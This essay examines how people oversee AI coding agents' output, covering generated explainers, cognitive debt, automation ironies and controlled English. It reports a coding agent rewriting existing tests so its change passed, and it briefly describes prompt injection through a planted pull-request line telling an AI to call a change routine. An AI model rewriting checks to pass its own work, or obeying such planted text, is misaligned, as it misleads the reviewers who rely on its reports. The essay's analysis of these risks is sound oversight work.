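# Explainers, diagrams and disposable software as tools for human oversight of AI output

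## What it means to oversee work a model has done

Human oversight of an AI model means directing what it does, checking what it produces and, where needed, correcting or stopping it. Much of the current concern is about language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write text or computer code on request. Overseeing a two-paragraph answer mostly means reading it. Oversight gets harder when the model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser. An agent can change thousands of lines of code, and someone has to decide what to do with those changes.

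A model can help that person by producing aids to understanding alongside the work. One such aid is an explainer, which is a document, web page or video that a model generates to help someone understand a piece of work. Another is disposable software, which is a small program that a model writes for one task or one reader and that nobody plans to maintain. The clearest examples come from programming, because agents already write so much of the code.

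### From request to result

*Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (Toub, 2026), published by Microsoft, is an unusually detailed record of delegating work to an agent. The agent worked in the codebase of about 14 million lines behind .NET, the company's platform for building and running programs. On 6 January 2026 Toub, an engineer on the .NET team, was flying to Redmond with no way to charge a laptop, and used a phone to give the agent a cleanup task.

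Many files contained conditions of the form "include these lines only when building for version 9 or later". The team no longer built for earlier versions, so the conditions were always true and some of the code beside them could never run. Toub typed out the goal and a strategy, which was to delete the condition in files that serve only modern .NET and replace it with a simpler one in files that also serve the older .NET Framework.

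The agent was Copilot, from GitHub, the site where the .NET team keeps its code. VS Code's documentation page *GitHub Copilot cloud agent* describes how it works. The agent first opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change that people review before merging it into the main code. The proposal is empty at first. The agent then explores the code, edits files in an isolated environment on GitHub's servers, builds the program and can run the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the main one behaves as it should. Finally, it describes the change in Markdown, which is plain text with marks for headings, bold type and tables, and asks the person who set the task for a review. GitHub says the session log shows the model's reasoning and the tools it used to make and check its changes.

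Toub's pull request ended up changing 112 files, adding 316 lines and removing 2,404. A reviewer judging it starts with the diff, the list of lines that a change adds, removes or alters. In the talk *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, Litt (2026), a design engineer at the software company Notion, describes the typical diff as a pile of files in alphabetical order with no explanation.

The agent's first attempt was incomplete because it had searched only part of the code, and many of the old conditions remained in the test files. Toub told it to search everything, and it found and fixed the rest. A reviewer could easily have missed the gap. The leftover conditions are always true, so the program would behave the same with or without the missing edits, and running its tests would not reveal them. The diff wouldn't help much either, because it lists the lines that changed and omits the ones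 the agent missed.

A reviewer can merge such a pull request, send it back with comments, fix it by hand or close it. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* recommends reviewing it as thoroughly as any other contribution. Where a project requires approvals, the approval of the person who requested the work does not count, so somebody else has to review it as well. The agent opened 878 pull requests in .NET's main repository over the ten months. The team had merged 535 of them and closed 253 when Toub gathered the figures, and 90 were still open. People had added their own changes to just over half of the merged ones. Toub estimates that carefully reviewing a complicated pull request takes at least 30 to 60 minutes.

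### Verification and understanding

A reviewer may want to verify a model's work or to understand it. Verification establishes whether the work is correct, and a person or a machine can do it. Understanding means having a mental model of the work good enough to explain it, predict its behavior and change it. Anyone who reads code closely gets some of both, but it is possible to have either without the other.

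An extreme case of verification without understanding occurred in mathematics in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about a function that encodes the prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's language model. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, there was a four-page note but no paper, and the proof came only as source code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in the result.

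Hardly anyone can follow the proof, though. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the unreleased written version is 60,000 pages long and that Alpöge said it was held back because posting a "massive unreadable travesty" would be "obviously inappropriate". On 25 November, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) still described the proof as lacking a complete human explanation. Mathematicians can rely on the theorem, but few of them can say why it holds until somebody writes that explanation.

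The opposite case is more common. A programmer can read a proposed speed-up and understand what it does and why it should be faster, but still not know whether it is, because speed depends on details of the machine that the code doesn't show. The .NET team at Microsoft ran into this with a change to how its code handles Unicode, the standard for representing the world's writing systems. A maintainer asked the agent to test the change with benchmarks, which are timed runs on real hardware. The results were disappointing, and the agent found that the approach was flawed and tried a better one. The team eventually closed the pull request. It requires measurements for every performance change, whoever wrote it.

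Tests can often verify a model's work with little effort, but somebody has to understand what the tests are for. In another case from the same record, Toub asked the agent to act on a complaint about regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. .NET accepted an odd-looking pattern that the complaint said it should reject. The agent changed the code neatly and also changed the existing tests so that they would pass. Reading those edits, Toub realized that the old tests had recorded a deliberate design decision, and closed both the pull request and the complaint. Passing tests would have been no evidence that the change was a good idea, because the agent had rewritten the tests to fit it. Toub also warns that the agent sometimes writes new tests that treat an existing bug as the correct result. This matters a good deal because about two thirds of the lines the agent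 adds are test code.

A person can also have neither. Litt asked Claude to move a personal website from one web framework to another, and Claude wrote a script to do it. Litt did not know the new framework and could only say, "I guess that looks about right."

For Litt, the problem with only approving or rejecting a model's work goes beyond the risk of a bug. People can understand the work in order to verify it, but agents are getting better at judging whether to approve it themselves. People also need to understand the work in order to participate in it, because that understanding lets them come up with the next idea for the project. Without it, they build up what programmers call cognitive debt, the gap between how well they understand a system and how well they need to understand it to work on it.

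### Karpathy's proposal

In early October 2026, Andrej Karpathy posted suggestions on X for closing such gaps. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI, directed AI at Tesla from 2017 to 2022 and joined Anthropic in May 2026, according to 杨's *卡帕西辟谣* (2026). 财新网's *【商圈】超级科技网红卡帕希* (2026) also credits him with the idea of "vibe coding", which loosely means describing the software you want and accepting the model's code without reading much of it.

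The post on Karpathy's X account opens with a prediction that people will spend more and more of their time understanding the output of language models, then ranks the formats they can ask for. The lowest-ranked format is text in Simplified Technical English (ASD-STE100), a controlled language that the European aerospace industry developed in the 1980s so that technicians who were not native English speakers could follow aircraft maintenance manuals. According to 华尔街见闻's *AI大神Karpathy最新洞察*, a Chinese commentary on the post, the language has about 900 approved words with one meaning each, and its rules favor short sentences in the active voice. Readers who find the result too stiff can ask the model to follow the rules only 80% of the way.

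Karpathy ranks diagrams next, because people often find a picture easier to take in than a page of prose. Above them are HTML web pages, which a model can fill with styling, animation and interactive elements. He puts custom explainer videos at the top. His example is a video on whatever topic the person needs, narrated by a synthetic voice and made in the style of 3Blue1Brown, a channel known for its mathematical animations.

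The reason for all this, given at the end of the post, is that human work will move up to "oversight and understanding" as models do more of the low-level work on their own. Models can help with that too. Intelligence and code are now so abundant that people can ask for large, custom "discardable software artifacts" that nobody would once have thought worth the effort.

In an earlier post from the spring, *On HTML as the current best default for LLM output*, Karpathy (2026) described a progression from raw text to Markdown to HTML and eventually to interactive video generated directly by a neural network, though the technology for that last step did not yet exist. He argued that images are the quickest way to get information into a person because around a third of the brain deals with vision. Pike (2026), in *Building for Voice In, Visuals Out*, agreed that visual output suits AI but expected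 it to be a while before general-purpose agents reliably returned good web pages for arbitrary requests.

Then in June, Karpathy described wanting more and more software now that it comes "on a tap", including explainers, dashboards and "bespoke single-use apps". Willison (2026), who recorded the remark on a widely read programming blog, was also reconsidering the habit of asking models for Markdown. Markdown made sense when GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could handle only 8,192 tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), because HTML uses more tokens. That limit is now gone, and an explanation in HTML can include diagrams, interactive controls and links for moving around the page.

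The ranking rests on Karpathy's own trials and on an argument about how quickly people absorb images. These are a reasonable basis for a tip, but they don't show whether someone who watched the video could explain or change the work any better than someone who read the text.

### Three claims in one

The October post combines three claims that need separate evidence. One is that human work is moving toward understanding what models produce. This claim is about how people spend their time, and it could turn out false even if agents wrote every line of code. People might spend the hours they save thinking up more tasks, or just use what the agent built. Karpathy's account of a project later that October is consistent with either. Karpathy (2026), in *HackerTube*, describes taking about two hours to make a website of YouTube videos recommended by commenters on the programmers' forum Hacker News.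 Karpathy reports no longer reading or writing code at all, only talking to Claude, and lists the manual work as creating an access key, starting up a server and buying a domain name. The list does not include studying how the site works, which may be unnecessary for a hobby site.

The post also claims that generated aids improve understanding. The test is whether people who have used one can explain the change, predict what the program will do, and find the fault in it. Feeling that they understand is much weaker evidence. Another difficulty is that the aid usually comes from the same kind of model as the work, and sometimes from the same session. Suppose Toub's agent had produced an explainer straight after its first attempt at the cleaning job. The explainer could have described every changed file clearly and accurately, with diagrams, without mentioning the files the agent had failed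 to search.

The most demanding claim is that the improvement is large enough for people to keep up. If an aid doubled the speed at which reviewers understood changes but the agents' output tripled, the reviewers would still fall further behind every month. The difficulty of the work matters too, since an explainer good enough to make the Riemann proof clear to number theorists might leave everyone else taking it on trust. Producing work for others to review has also become very easy. Toub started the cleaning job and eight other pull requests on that flight, between scenes of a movie, and estimated that the nine together created five to nine hours of reviewing for the team.

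## The case for people understanding the work, and the case against

Karpathy's proposal assumes that people should understand what their agents produce. He made the point more directly in an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia: "You can outsource your thinking, but you can't outsource your understanding." According to Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy was describing how he had become a bottleneck in his own projects. He still had to know what he was trying to build, why it was worth building and how to direct the agents.

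Taken literally, the remark is hard to dispute, because having an agent study a program won't give you an understanding of it. But you may not need to understand the program, just as most people drive without knowing how an engine works. Whether people need to understand an agent's work depends on what they would use the understanding for.

### Understanding in order to verify

The obvious reason for people to understand an agent's work is to catch its mistakes before they do harm. Litt considers this a slightly wrong answer to why understanding matters, because agents are getting better at checking their own work. Anyone who studies the work only to check it will have less reason to do so with every new model.

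This reply is that checking doesn't require a person, and machines already do a lot of it. Engineers can write tests, fuzz a program (run it on huge numbers of random or malformed inputs to see whether it crashes), and log a trace of what it did at each step. Someone reading code has to work out what it will do, and few people can keep that up for thousands of lines. A fuzzer can try millions of inputs overnight, and a trace records what actually happened. The .NET team learned more about its Unicode change from timing it than from reading it. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 articles, blog posts and papers on how programmers lose track of their software. One programmer it quotes sees no need to trust a model's output, because the output can be checked against the specification.

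All of this depends on somebody stating the goal in a form that a machine can check. Karpathy's MenuGen, an app that turns a photo of a restaurant menu into pictures of the dishes, shows how that can go wrong. The agent that wrote it matched each customer's Google login to their Stripe payment account by email address instead of a permanent user ID. This worked until a customer used a different address for each account. A test that used the same address for both would have passed, and a fuzzer looking for crashes would have found nothing. The right test is easy to write once somebody thinks of the customer with two addresses. To think of that case, a person has to understand how customers behave and what the app is for, but may not need to read the code.

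Some goals are much harder to turn into a test. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. According to Dubach, Karpathy explains this kind of unevenness by noting that AI companies train models by rewarding success, and the reward is much easier to automate when a machine can check the result. If that is right, agents should also learn to check their own work fastest in areas where checking was already easy. Litt's reply is then very strong for a proof in Lean or a program with an exact specification, but weaker for a research paper, where it took experts to establish that the work wasn't good enough.

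### Understanding in order to participate

Litt's own argument, that people need understanding to participate, would hold even if agents never made a mistake. A project involves many rounds of work with an agent, and people come up with each next step using the concepts they already have about the system.

One of Litt's examples is a change that made the garden in a video game look three-dimensional. The explainer for it taught isometric projection, a way of drawing depth in which distant objects don't shrink. Someone who understands that can ask, for example, whether a tall rock should hide the flowers behind it, a question that may never occur to someone who has only seen that the garden looks nicer. Litt adds that teammates who share a mental model also share a vocabulary, so they can discuss new ideas quickly.

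Willison (2026) describes generating whole features from prompts without reviewing the code, which worked surprisingly well. But each new feature was harder to reason about than the last, and eventually Willison could no longer decide with confidence where to take the projects. More testing would not have fixed this, because the problem was deciding what to build.

The weakest premise is that the next idea has to come from a person. Agents can propose features too, and a manager can choose among proposals without reading any code. But somebody still has to judge which proposals are worthwhile, an open-ended question that tests don't settle. The argument also doesn't establish how much detail people need. Karpathy was able to steer HackerTube without reading its code because he knew what he wanted the site to do. Someone deciding how the site should store its data would need to know more about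 how it works.

### Cognitive debt

Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, writes about what happens as such gaps accumulate. Programmers have long used the term "technical debt" for the extra work that shortcuts in their code cause later. In *Cognitive debt* (2026), Storey argues that going fast can also create a debt in developers' minds, even when the code is good. She draws on the computer scientist Peter Naur, who argued in 1985 that a program includes both its source code and a theory in its programmers' minds about what it does, how it carries out their intentions and how they can change it.

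Storey saw students lose this theory in an entrepreneurship course where teams were building software products. Around the seventh or eighth week, one team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but when they talked it through with Storey, none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to fit together.

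The general argument for understanding the work is that people who write code, even bad code, have to build at least a partial mental model of it, while people who accept an agent's code don't. On this view, changing a program safely requires such a model, so a team that delegates can go very fast and then get stuck when the program has to change.

Tavantzis and colleagues count missing understanding as cognitive debt only if a person or team needs it for current or future software work. If one member knows how the payment system works and the others know whom to ask, the team has no cognitive debt until that person leaves. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that other researchers use the same term for a decline in an individual's own engagement and skills. These are different problems, because an excellent programmer may have no idea how a particular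 system works.

In a longer article, *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), Storey distinguishes cognitive debt, a lack of understanding among the people working on a system, from intent debt. Intent debt builds up in documents, tests and other records when nobody writes down a system's goals, its constraints and the reasons for its design. Storey notes that a small startup can have low cognitive debt and high intent debt if everyone understands the project but nobody has documented it for newcomers. Another team might have excellent documents and still not understand its system.

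A model writing an explainer can read a program and describe what it does, but if nobody recorded why the program is that way, any reason it gives is a guess. One of the programmers in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues complains that AI will invent a reason and state it confidently. Storey also warns against having AI write the documentation along with the code, because the team then appears to understand the system and the debt becomes harder to detect.

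In the review, programmers say the debt goes unnoticed while the tests pass and shows up when someone has to change the code or deal with an outage. One describes a repair that would take ten minutes with someone who understood the system and four hours without. But most of the 76 sources are articles by individual practitioners, who may be unusually enthusiastic or unusually skeptical about AI. The sources are also not fully independent, since many respond to Storey's post, though the review left out those that merely restated it. The review doesn't estimate how common the problem is. It does cite some experimental support, a study by Alakmeh and colleagues in which people who let AI direct the work finished their tasks but were less able to explain them.

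Some programmers think this is just bad engineering, and that clear specifications, careful reviews and good documentation would prevent it. Storey agrees in principle in *cognitive debt revisited* (2026), but argues that AI has made it so easy to add to a system that even disciplined teams have to deliberately hold back.

### Why a team might take on the debt

In *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, the engineer Vivek Haldar says he thinks the word "debt" biases the discussion. He points out that people take out mortgages to live in houses decades before they could pay cash, and that financiers call borrowing "leverage". A startup that doesn't yet know whether anyone wants its product should try out ideas rather than waste time perfecting its code. Storey's students were in that position, and she grants that they were right to focus on quick feedback. Willison also thinks that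 a lot of code isn't worth studying. If a feature fetches and displays data, you can try it and make a very good guess at how it works.

The case against needing to understand the work is strongest for disposable software. Nobody will have to change a program that its user deletes tomorrow, so nobody will need to understand its code later. Code that is easy to generate can also help a team regain understanding it has lost. Storey suggests that a team could have an agent rebuild a feature its members no longer understand, with different tests or a new design, and learn about the feature in the process.

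Haldar's more ambitious argument is about abstraction. Nobody can keep a whole computer in mind, from the app down through the operating system to the physics of the chip. Programming has advanced by adding layers that let people safely forget the ones below. Programmers don't inspect the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their code. Haldar thinks that for some kinds of apps, it is already enough to keep the specification, because an agent can regenerate the code. If agents are the next layer, not understanding their code may be a sign of progress. Haldar still wants people to understand the layer that matters for the decision they are making.

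Programmers can ignore what a compiler does because a programming language has exact rules and the compiler very rarely breaks them. A request in English has no such rules, so the agent has to fill the gaps with assumptions, as it did with MenuGen's email addresses. The comparison with a compiler therefore works best when somebody has written a specification precise enough for a machine to check. Human engineers also work from vague requests, and their managers trust them without reading their code, but those engineers usually remember what they did and can answer questions about it later. According to one of the sources that Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed, the knowledge in an AI coding session is lost when the session ends, unless somebody saved it.

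The comparison with a mortgage has a similar weakness, because people with mortgages know how much they owe, while cognitive debt is hard to see. Storey cites research by Shaw and Nave, who found that people who accept AI answers with little scrutiny become more confident even when the answers are wrong. A team might sensibly decide to take on some debt and end up with far more than it intended. Haldar's argument is good advice for teams that can tell which parts of a system they may have to change, but many programmers in the review say they discovered the debt only when it was already causing trouble.

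### What automation does to supervisors

Haldar agrees that agents are not compilers yet, and thinks programmers are now in the worst position, with agents that are almost good enough to trust. Programmers have to catch rare failures, but no longer do the work that used to teach them how the system behaves. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), mainly in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automated whatever they could and left operators to watch the machinery and take over when it failed.

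Taking over an automated process requires skills that monitoring it doesn't maintain. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner keeps overshooting. Because physical skills fade without use, an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again. The operator usually has to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running.

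Knowledge also depends on practice. People more easily recall what they use often, and Bainbridge argued that operators learn how a process behaves only by working with it and seeing the results. The first people to supervise an automated plant may have run it by hand and can draw on that experience, but their successors can't. Operators also need time to work out what the plant is currently doing. Some who ran processes manually came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

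Watching is difficult too. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) similarly argues that users of AI agents may go on prompting and approving while paying only superficial attention. Even a fully attentive operator has no sound basis for deciding which of a computer's decisions to accept if the plant uses the computer because human judgment isn't good enough for those decisions.

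Not all of this applies to someone reviewing an agent's code. A pull request can usually wait, and Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they had time. Reviewers also tend to have too much to look at, which is a different problem from watching a display on which little happens. The point about practice applies much better. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends it to agents with the slogan "Oversight degrades the overseer", though it argues from earlier research on automation.

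Both sides can cite Bainbridge. People who are expected to step in need regular practice, and supervisors of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice on the job. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or else training them on simulators. But if people are bad at watching for rare faults, it may be better to build automatic checks, and Bainbridge recommended alarms for this. Making people responsible for checks they can't carry out may even do harm. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), in 2022 Green examined 41 government policies requiring human oversight of algorithms and concluded that people largely couldn't do what the policies required. The policies could make a flawed system look legitimate and give a false sense of security.

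Bainbridge also speculated that operators might learn little from a display so clear that it took no thought to absorb, while noting that it would still help them react quickly. Research on memory had suggested that people remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning. If the same is true of explainers, the formats in Karpathy's ranking that are easiest to take in may not teach the most.

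### Eight tutors and an AI assistant

Most writing about what oversight is like as a job relies on theory or short laboratory studies. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The 159 students used an AI assistant to work through exercises. Besides their normal teaching and grading, the tutors read anonymous logs of these conversations and, for at least five a week, wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. Students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant over the term, so the tutors skipped most of them.

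The workload was manageable, but the tutors found the task repetitive, boring and tiring. They also couldn't tell whether their feedback made any difference. For most of the term it didn't, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before letting it affect students.

In the ninth week the researchers changed the interface and used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions, mainly to shorten its explanations and make its hints less revealing. Tutors liked being able to filter conversations and share interesting ones with each other. In the questionnaires, seven of the eight felt more competent at the task than before and one felt the same. But they still doubted that their interventions mattered, and all but one rated the task the same or worse than before at connecting them with other people. These ratings are suggestive at best, because they come from eight tutors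 who had used the new interface for only about three weeks. The study measured how the tutors experienced the work, so it can't show whether they got better at catching the assistant's errors.

The tutors' most serious difficulty was that nobody had decided what the assistant should do. One tutor noticed that they had objected to something in one conversation and to its opposite in another. Several asked for a common standard. Faas and colleagues argue that better software can help people discuss a standard, but that the teaching team or whoever else runs the assistant has to choose it. Until they do, neither a machine nor a tutor who fully understands the conversation has anything to check the assistant against.

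Some tutors found the work rewarding because they learned from the assistant's answers. The researchers see a risk in encouraging this, since overseers need judgment that is at least partly independent of the system they are judging. A tutor who has learned what a good hint looks like by reading the assistant's hints will have trouble noticing when those hints are poor.

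## Written explainers of a finished piece of work

The simplest aid a model can produce is a written explanation of a finished piece of work. Copilot already writes a short one when it describes its changes in a pull request. An explainer is longer and begins with background, because its reader may not know the part of the program that changed.

### Litt's /explain-diff

The explainer that taught isometric projection came from /explain-diff, a saved prompt that Litt uses every day. After an agent finishes some work, the programmer runs the prompt on a diff, a pull request or a branch (a separate copy of the code where someone is preparing a change). *Explain Diff* asks the model for four sections in a fixed order.

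The model first reads the change and explores the surrounding code, since a diff leaves out nearly everything that stayed the same. It then writes a background section on the existing system. Because the reader's prior knowledge is unknown, Litt has the model write this section twice, first in depth for beginners and then more narrowly on the parts that matter for the change. Experienced readers can skip the beginners' version.

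The next section, on intuition, uses diagrams and small invented examples to explain the essence of the change before showing any code. For a fix for MenuGen's payment bug, it might follow a customer with two email addresses, whose payment the old program fails to find and the new one finds.

The model goes through the code only after that. The usual diff is in alphabetical order, so a reviewer may come across a line that uses a new function long before the function itself. Litt asks the model to group the changes and order them sensibly, with explanations around short extracts of code, and calls the result a "literate diff". The name echoes literate programming, which tlehman's *litprog-skill* describes as Donald Knuth's 1984 idea of writing a program as an essay for human readers with the code embedded in it. A computer can extract the working program from such an essay, so the essay has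 to contain all of the code. The model writes a literate diff afterwards as a separate document, so the document can omit a change without breaking anything.

Litt always reads the explainer first, then the ordinary diff. The explainer is one long web page that ends with a short quiz, and Litt sometimes prints it and takes it to a café to concentrate. Litt finds a literate diff faster to review than a raw one, and many coworkers at Notion have found the prompt valuable, but these are impressions from daily use, not timed comparisons.

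The prompt doesn't mention the original request, the agent's plan or the session transcript. A model that runs it in the session where it did the work can still draw on that conversation, but one that runs it in a new session may have to guess why the changes were made. Other programmers have written versions that at least make such guesses easier to recognize. *Explain diff* (prathamdby, 2026) forbids claims about motive when the pull request details are missing, and *Explain Diff* (flpbalada, 2026) tells the model to separate facts from inferred intent.

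Someone can also plant instructions in the code to mislead the model, an attack called prompt injection. A commenter on Litt's prompt warned that running it on an untrusted codebase carries this risk. For example, a stranger's pull request might include a line telling any AI that reads it to describe the change as routine. The commenter suggested telling the model to ignore instructions inside the diff but wasn't sure how well this would work.

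### Explaining a whole program, or an agent's reasons

An explainer about a change isn't much use to someone who never understood the program. *Linear walkthroughs* describes how Willison ended up in that position, having had Claude write a slide presentation app for the Mac and paid no attention to the code. Willison then gave the finished code to a new Claude session and asked for a structured walkthrough.

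Claude wrote the walkthrough with Showboat, a tool Willison had built. Showboat lets an agent add notes to a document and insert the output of commands it runs, so Claude could include extracts of code without retyping them. The walkthrough covers all six source files. Willison learned a great deal from it about how such apps are structured, and some details of the programming language. He recommends the method to people who worry that AI will slow their learning.

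A reviewer who already knows a program would have to read a lot of familiar material in a walkthrough to find out what had changed. A walkthrough of six files is short enough to read, but nobody is going to read one that covers .NET's 14 million lines, so a team with a large codebase would have to ask for a walkthrough of one component at a time.

Both kinds of explainer mostly describe what the code does. *Beyond Autocomplete* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents CopilotLens, a tool that also tries to explain why the agent wrote it that way. CopilotLens is built on Kilo Code, an open-source coding agent. When the agent finishes a task, CopilotLens goes through the changed files one at a time, summarizing each change's purpose and linking to the code. The programmer can click for a second analysis, which compares one change with the rest of the codebase. It lists the existing files and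 functions that "likely guided" the agent, the coding conventions the agent followed, and other ways to do the same job, with their advantages and drawbacks.

Ye and colleagues describe this as reconstructing the agent's "thought process", but CopilotLens works backwards from the finished code. They chose this approach partly because methods that look inside a model need access that the companies behind the strongest models don't give. Those methods also tend to explain individual tokens, while a programmer wants to know about the plan. Because CopilotLens works from the output, it can explain code from any model.

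It also means that the reasons are inferences. CopilotLens might report that the agent modeled a new function on an existing one. The programmer can follow the link and see that the two are similar, but the agent may never have opened the older file and may have picked up the pattern in training. A session log, like the one Copilot keeps, would at least show whether the agent opened the file. The list of alternatives is more dependable in this respect, because it can help a reviewer whether or not the agent considered them. Ye and colleagues presented a design and left it to later work to test whether programmers understand more with CopilotLens.

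### An English for aircraft mechanics

A well-ordered explainer is still hard to use if its sentences are hard to read. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), Clark, Martin and Mahowald found that leading models overuse several constructions known to slow readers down, including rare word sequences, nouns turned into verbs, and inanimate subjects. The differences were smaller for a set of essays and varied between models. *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026) reports that the researchers think companies increasingly train models for math, code and reasoning, which favors packing in information over communicating it.

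*Pairing with AI #2*, a programmer's post about a Claude model, gives the example "The behavior I deleted the comment about still holds". The reader has to keep "the behavior" in mind while working out that Claude deleted a comment and left the behavior alone. To fix this, the programmer told Claude to state the main point before any qualifier, so that it would first report that the behavior still holds and then mention the comment in a separate sentence. The programmer added this rule to instructions based on ASD-STE100, the controlled language at the bottom of Karpathy's ranking.

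STEMG's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the group that maintains the standard, traces it to a 1979 request by European airlines, whose manuals came from many manufacturers writing in American English, British English or English as a second language. ASD, the industry association that owns the standard, dates the first release to 1986. The current version has 53 writing rules and a dictionary that lists about 900 approved words and suggests replacements for about 1,200 words to avoid.

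The limit of one meaning per word can be strict. "Fall" means to move down by the force of gravity, so a writer can't use it for a pressure that decreases. "About" means "concerned with", so a writer has to put "approximately 20 minutes" instead of "about 20 minutes". Approved words generally have only one part of speech, so "check" is a noun and mechanics "do a check". Where English has several words for the same thing, the dictionary keeps one, such as "start" instead of "begin", "commence" or "initiate". Writers can add the technical nouns and verbs of their own field, so a programmer could still write "database" or "merge".

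The rules also restrict length and sentence structure. Boeing, which has used software to check manuals against the standard since 1990, lists the limits that a computer can measure: at most 20 words per sentence in instructions and 25 in descriptions, six sentences per paragraph, and three nouns in a row. STEMG adds that a sentence must start with any condition the reader needs to know about, and that a description may use the passive voice only when nobody knows who or what did the action. The passive rule is useful for oversight because an agent that had updated the tests would have to say that it did so, rather than report that "the tests were updated".

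STEMG says the standard is not intended for general-purpose writing, though many of its principles work elsewhere, but programmers have started using it. For example, *Explain Diff* from skills.sh, an adaptation of Litt's prompt, tells the model to prefer the standard throughout the explainer.

### Who understands more

Early critics complained that these rules were supported only by intuition, and in the 1990s several researchers tested them. *To What Extent Does Text Simplification Entail a More Optimized Comprehension* (Jahchan, Condamines and Cannesson, 2016) reviews five experiments on work cards, the documents that tell aircraft mechanics how to do a job. Each compared ordinary cards with versions in Simplified English, as the language was then known. Two found better overall comprehension with Simplified English, and in both the gain came from the more difficult cards. None found that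 people worked significantly faster. In one, readers took longer to respond when the easy cards were in Simplified English.

The results for non-native speakers, the people simplified English was designed for, are surprisingly mixed. Chervak and colleagues, who ran one of the two successful experiments, recommended it especially for these readers and for long, hard cards. But the two experiments that tested only non-native speakers found no significant benefit. One of them, Stewart's *Effect of AECMA simplified English on the comprehension of aircraft maintenance procedures*, tested students training as electronics technicians. Both experiments could have missed a small benefit, and the simplified cards did not harm comprehension.

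These experiments tested all the rules together, so they can't show which ones matter. In *User-Centered Approach to Designing and Evaluating Controlled Languages in the Nuclear Industry*, Martel, Arguel and colleagues (2026) tested ten rules separately on 89 fluent French speakers, 55 of them nuclear engineers and the rest with no nuclear knowledge. They took 20 instructions from a nuclear plant's documents, wrote 20 cooking instructions with the same grammar, and rewrote each one to follow one of the rules. Participants read instructions one at a time and judged statements about them while remembering a three-digit number, which was meant to make them rely more on the wording than on prior knowledge.

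Avoiding negatives, writing quantities in digits, and using the standard phrases "X or more" and "X or less" each made everyone more accurate. Limiting sentences to 25 words, the aerospace standard's limit for descriptions, had no significant effect, and neither did putting conditions first. Participants saw only isolated sentences, so long ones might still tire readers over several pages. Even so, someone asking a model for a clearer explainer should probably worry more about double negatives than about sentence length.

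Marking conditions explicitly with "if" and "otherwise" helped with the cooking instructions, but it did not help engineers reading about nuclear plants, who could already work out what the ambiguous versions meant. Martel and colleagues therefore warn that testing a text only on experts can hide problems that would confuse a novice or a tired expert. By the same reasoning, the maintainer who knows a codebase best is a poor judge of whether an explainer would make sense to a new colleague.

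Models often cut sentences down to keywords in their summaries, which is not the same as simplifying them. Jahchan and colleagues describe a 1976 experiment for NASA in which Carol Simpson played spoken warnings to pilots, either as two words ("fuel low") or as a sentence ("The fuel pressure is low"). Pilots responded about a second sooner to the sentences, even though these took longer to say. Reading may differ from listening, but the aerospace standard also requires writers to keep small words such as "the".

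### One paragraph, rewritten

Suppose an agent repaired MenuGen's payment bug and reported the work in the dense style that programmers complain about. This invented report has 45 words:

The system looked up purchases by email, so when a user's Stripe and Google emails differed, it failed to link the purchase to their account and gave no error. It now credits purchases by persistent user ID, and the old email lookup is available only behind a migration flag. The backfill resolved all payments with a clear match, but those with more than one possible match still need to be reconciled.

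A version close to Simplified Technical English has 81:

> The app used to find payments by email address, so it missed those of customers who use one address for Google and another for Stripe. It now uses the permanent user ID, and also the email address if the migration flag is on. A script added the user ID to the old payments but didn't change those that matched more than one account. A person must examine them.

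The rewrite is much easier to understand for someone who doesn't know what an entitlement or a backfill is. It also makes it clearer that the job isn't finished, which is the most important fact for whoever has to act on the report. It replaces "Pending reconciliation", which is easy to skim past, with "A person must examine them", which is plainly a task for somebody.

But the rewrite omits the word "silently". The old program gave no error when it failed to find a payment, so other customers may have lost money without anyone noticing. A careful writer would add a sentence about this. Splitting up the last sentence also made it less accurate. In the dense version, the script dealt with "all unambiguous payments", which is correct. "A script added the user ID to the old payments" is false without the exception that follows, so someone who copies only that sentence into a status update will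 misinform the team.

The small vocabulary can also blur distinctions that programmers need. According to TechScribe's *ASD Simplified Technical English*, "make sure" replaces "verify", "check", "confirm" and "ensure". To a programmer, verifying that a file exists usually means looking for it, while ensuring that it exists may mean creating it, so an agent that reports it "made sure" the file existed could have done either.

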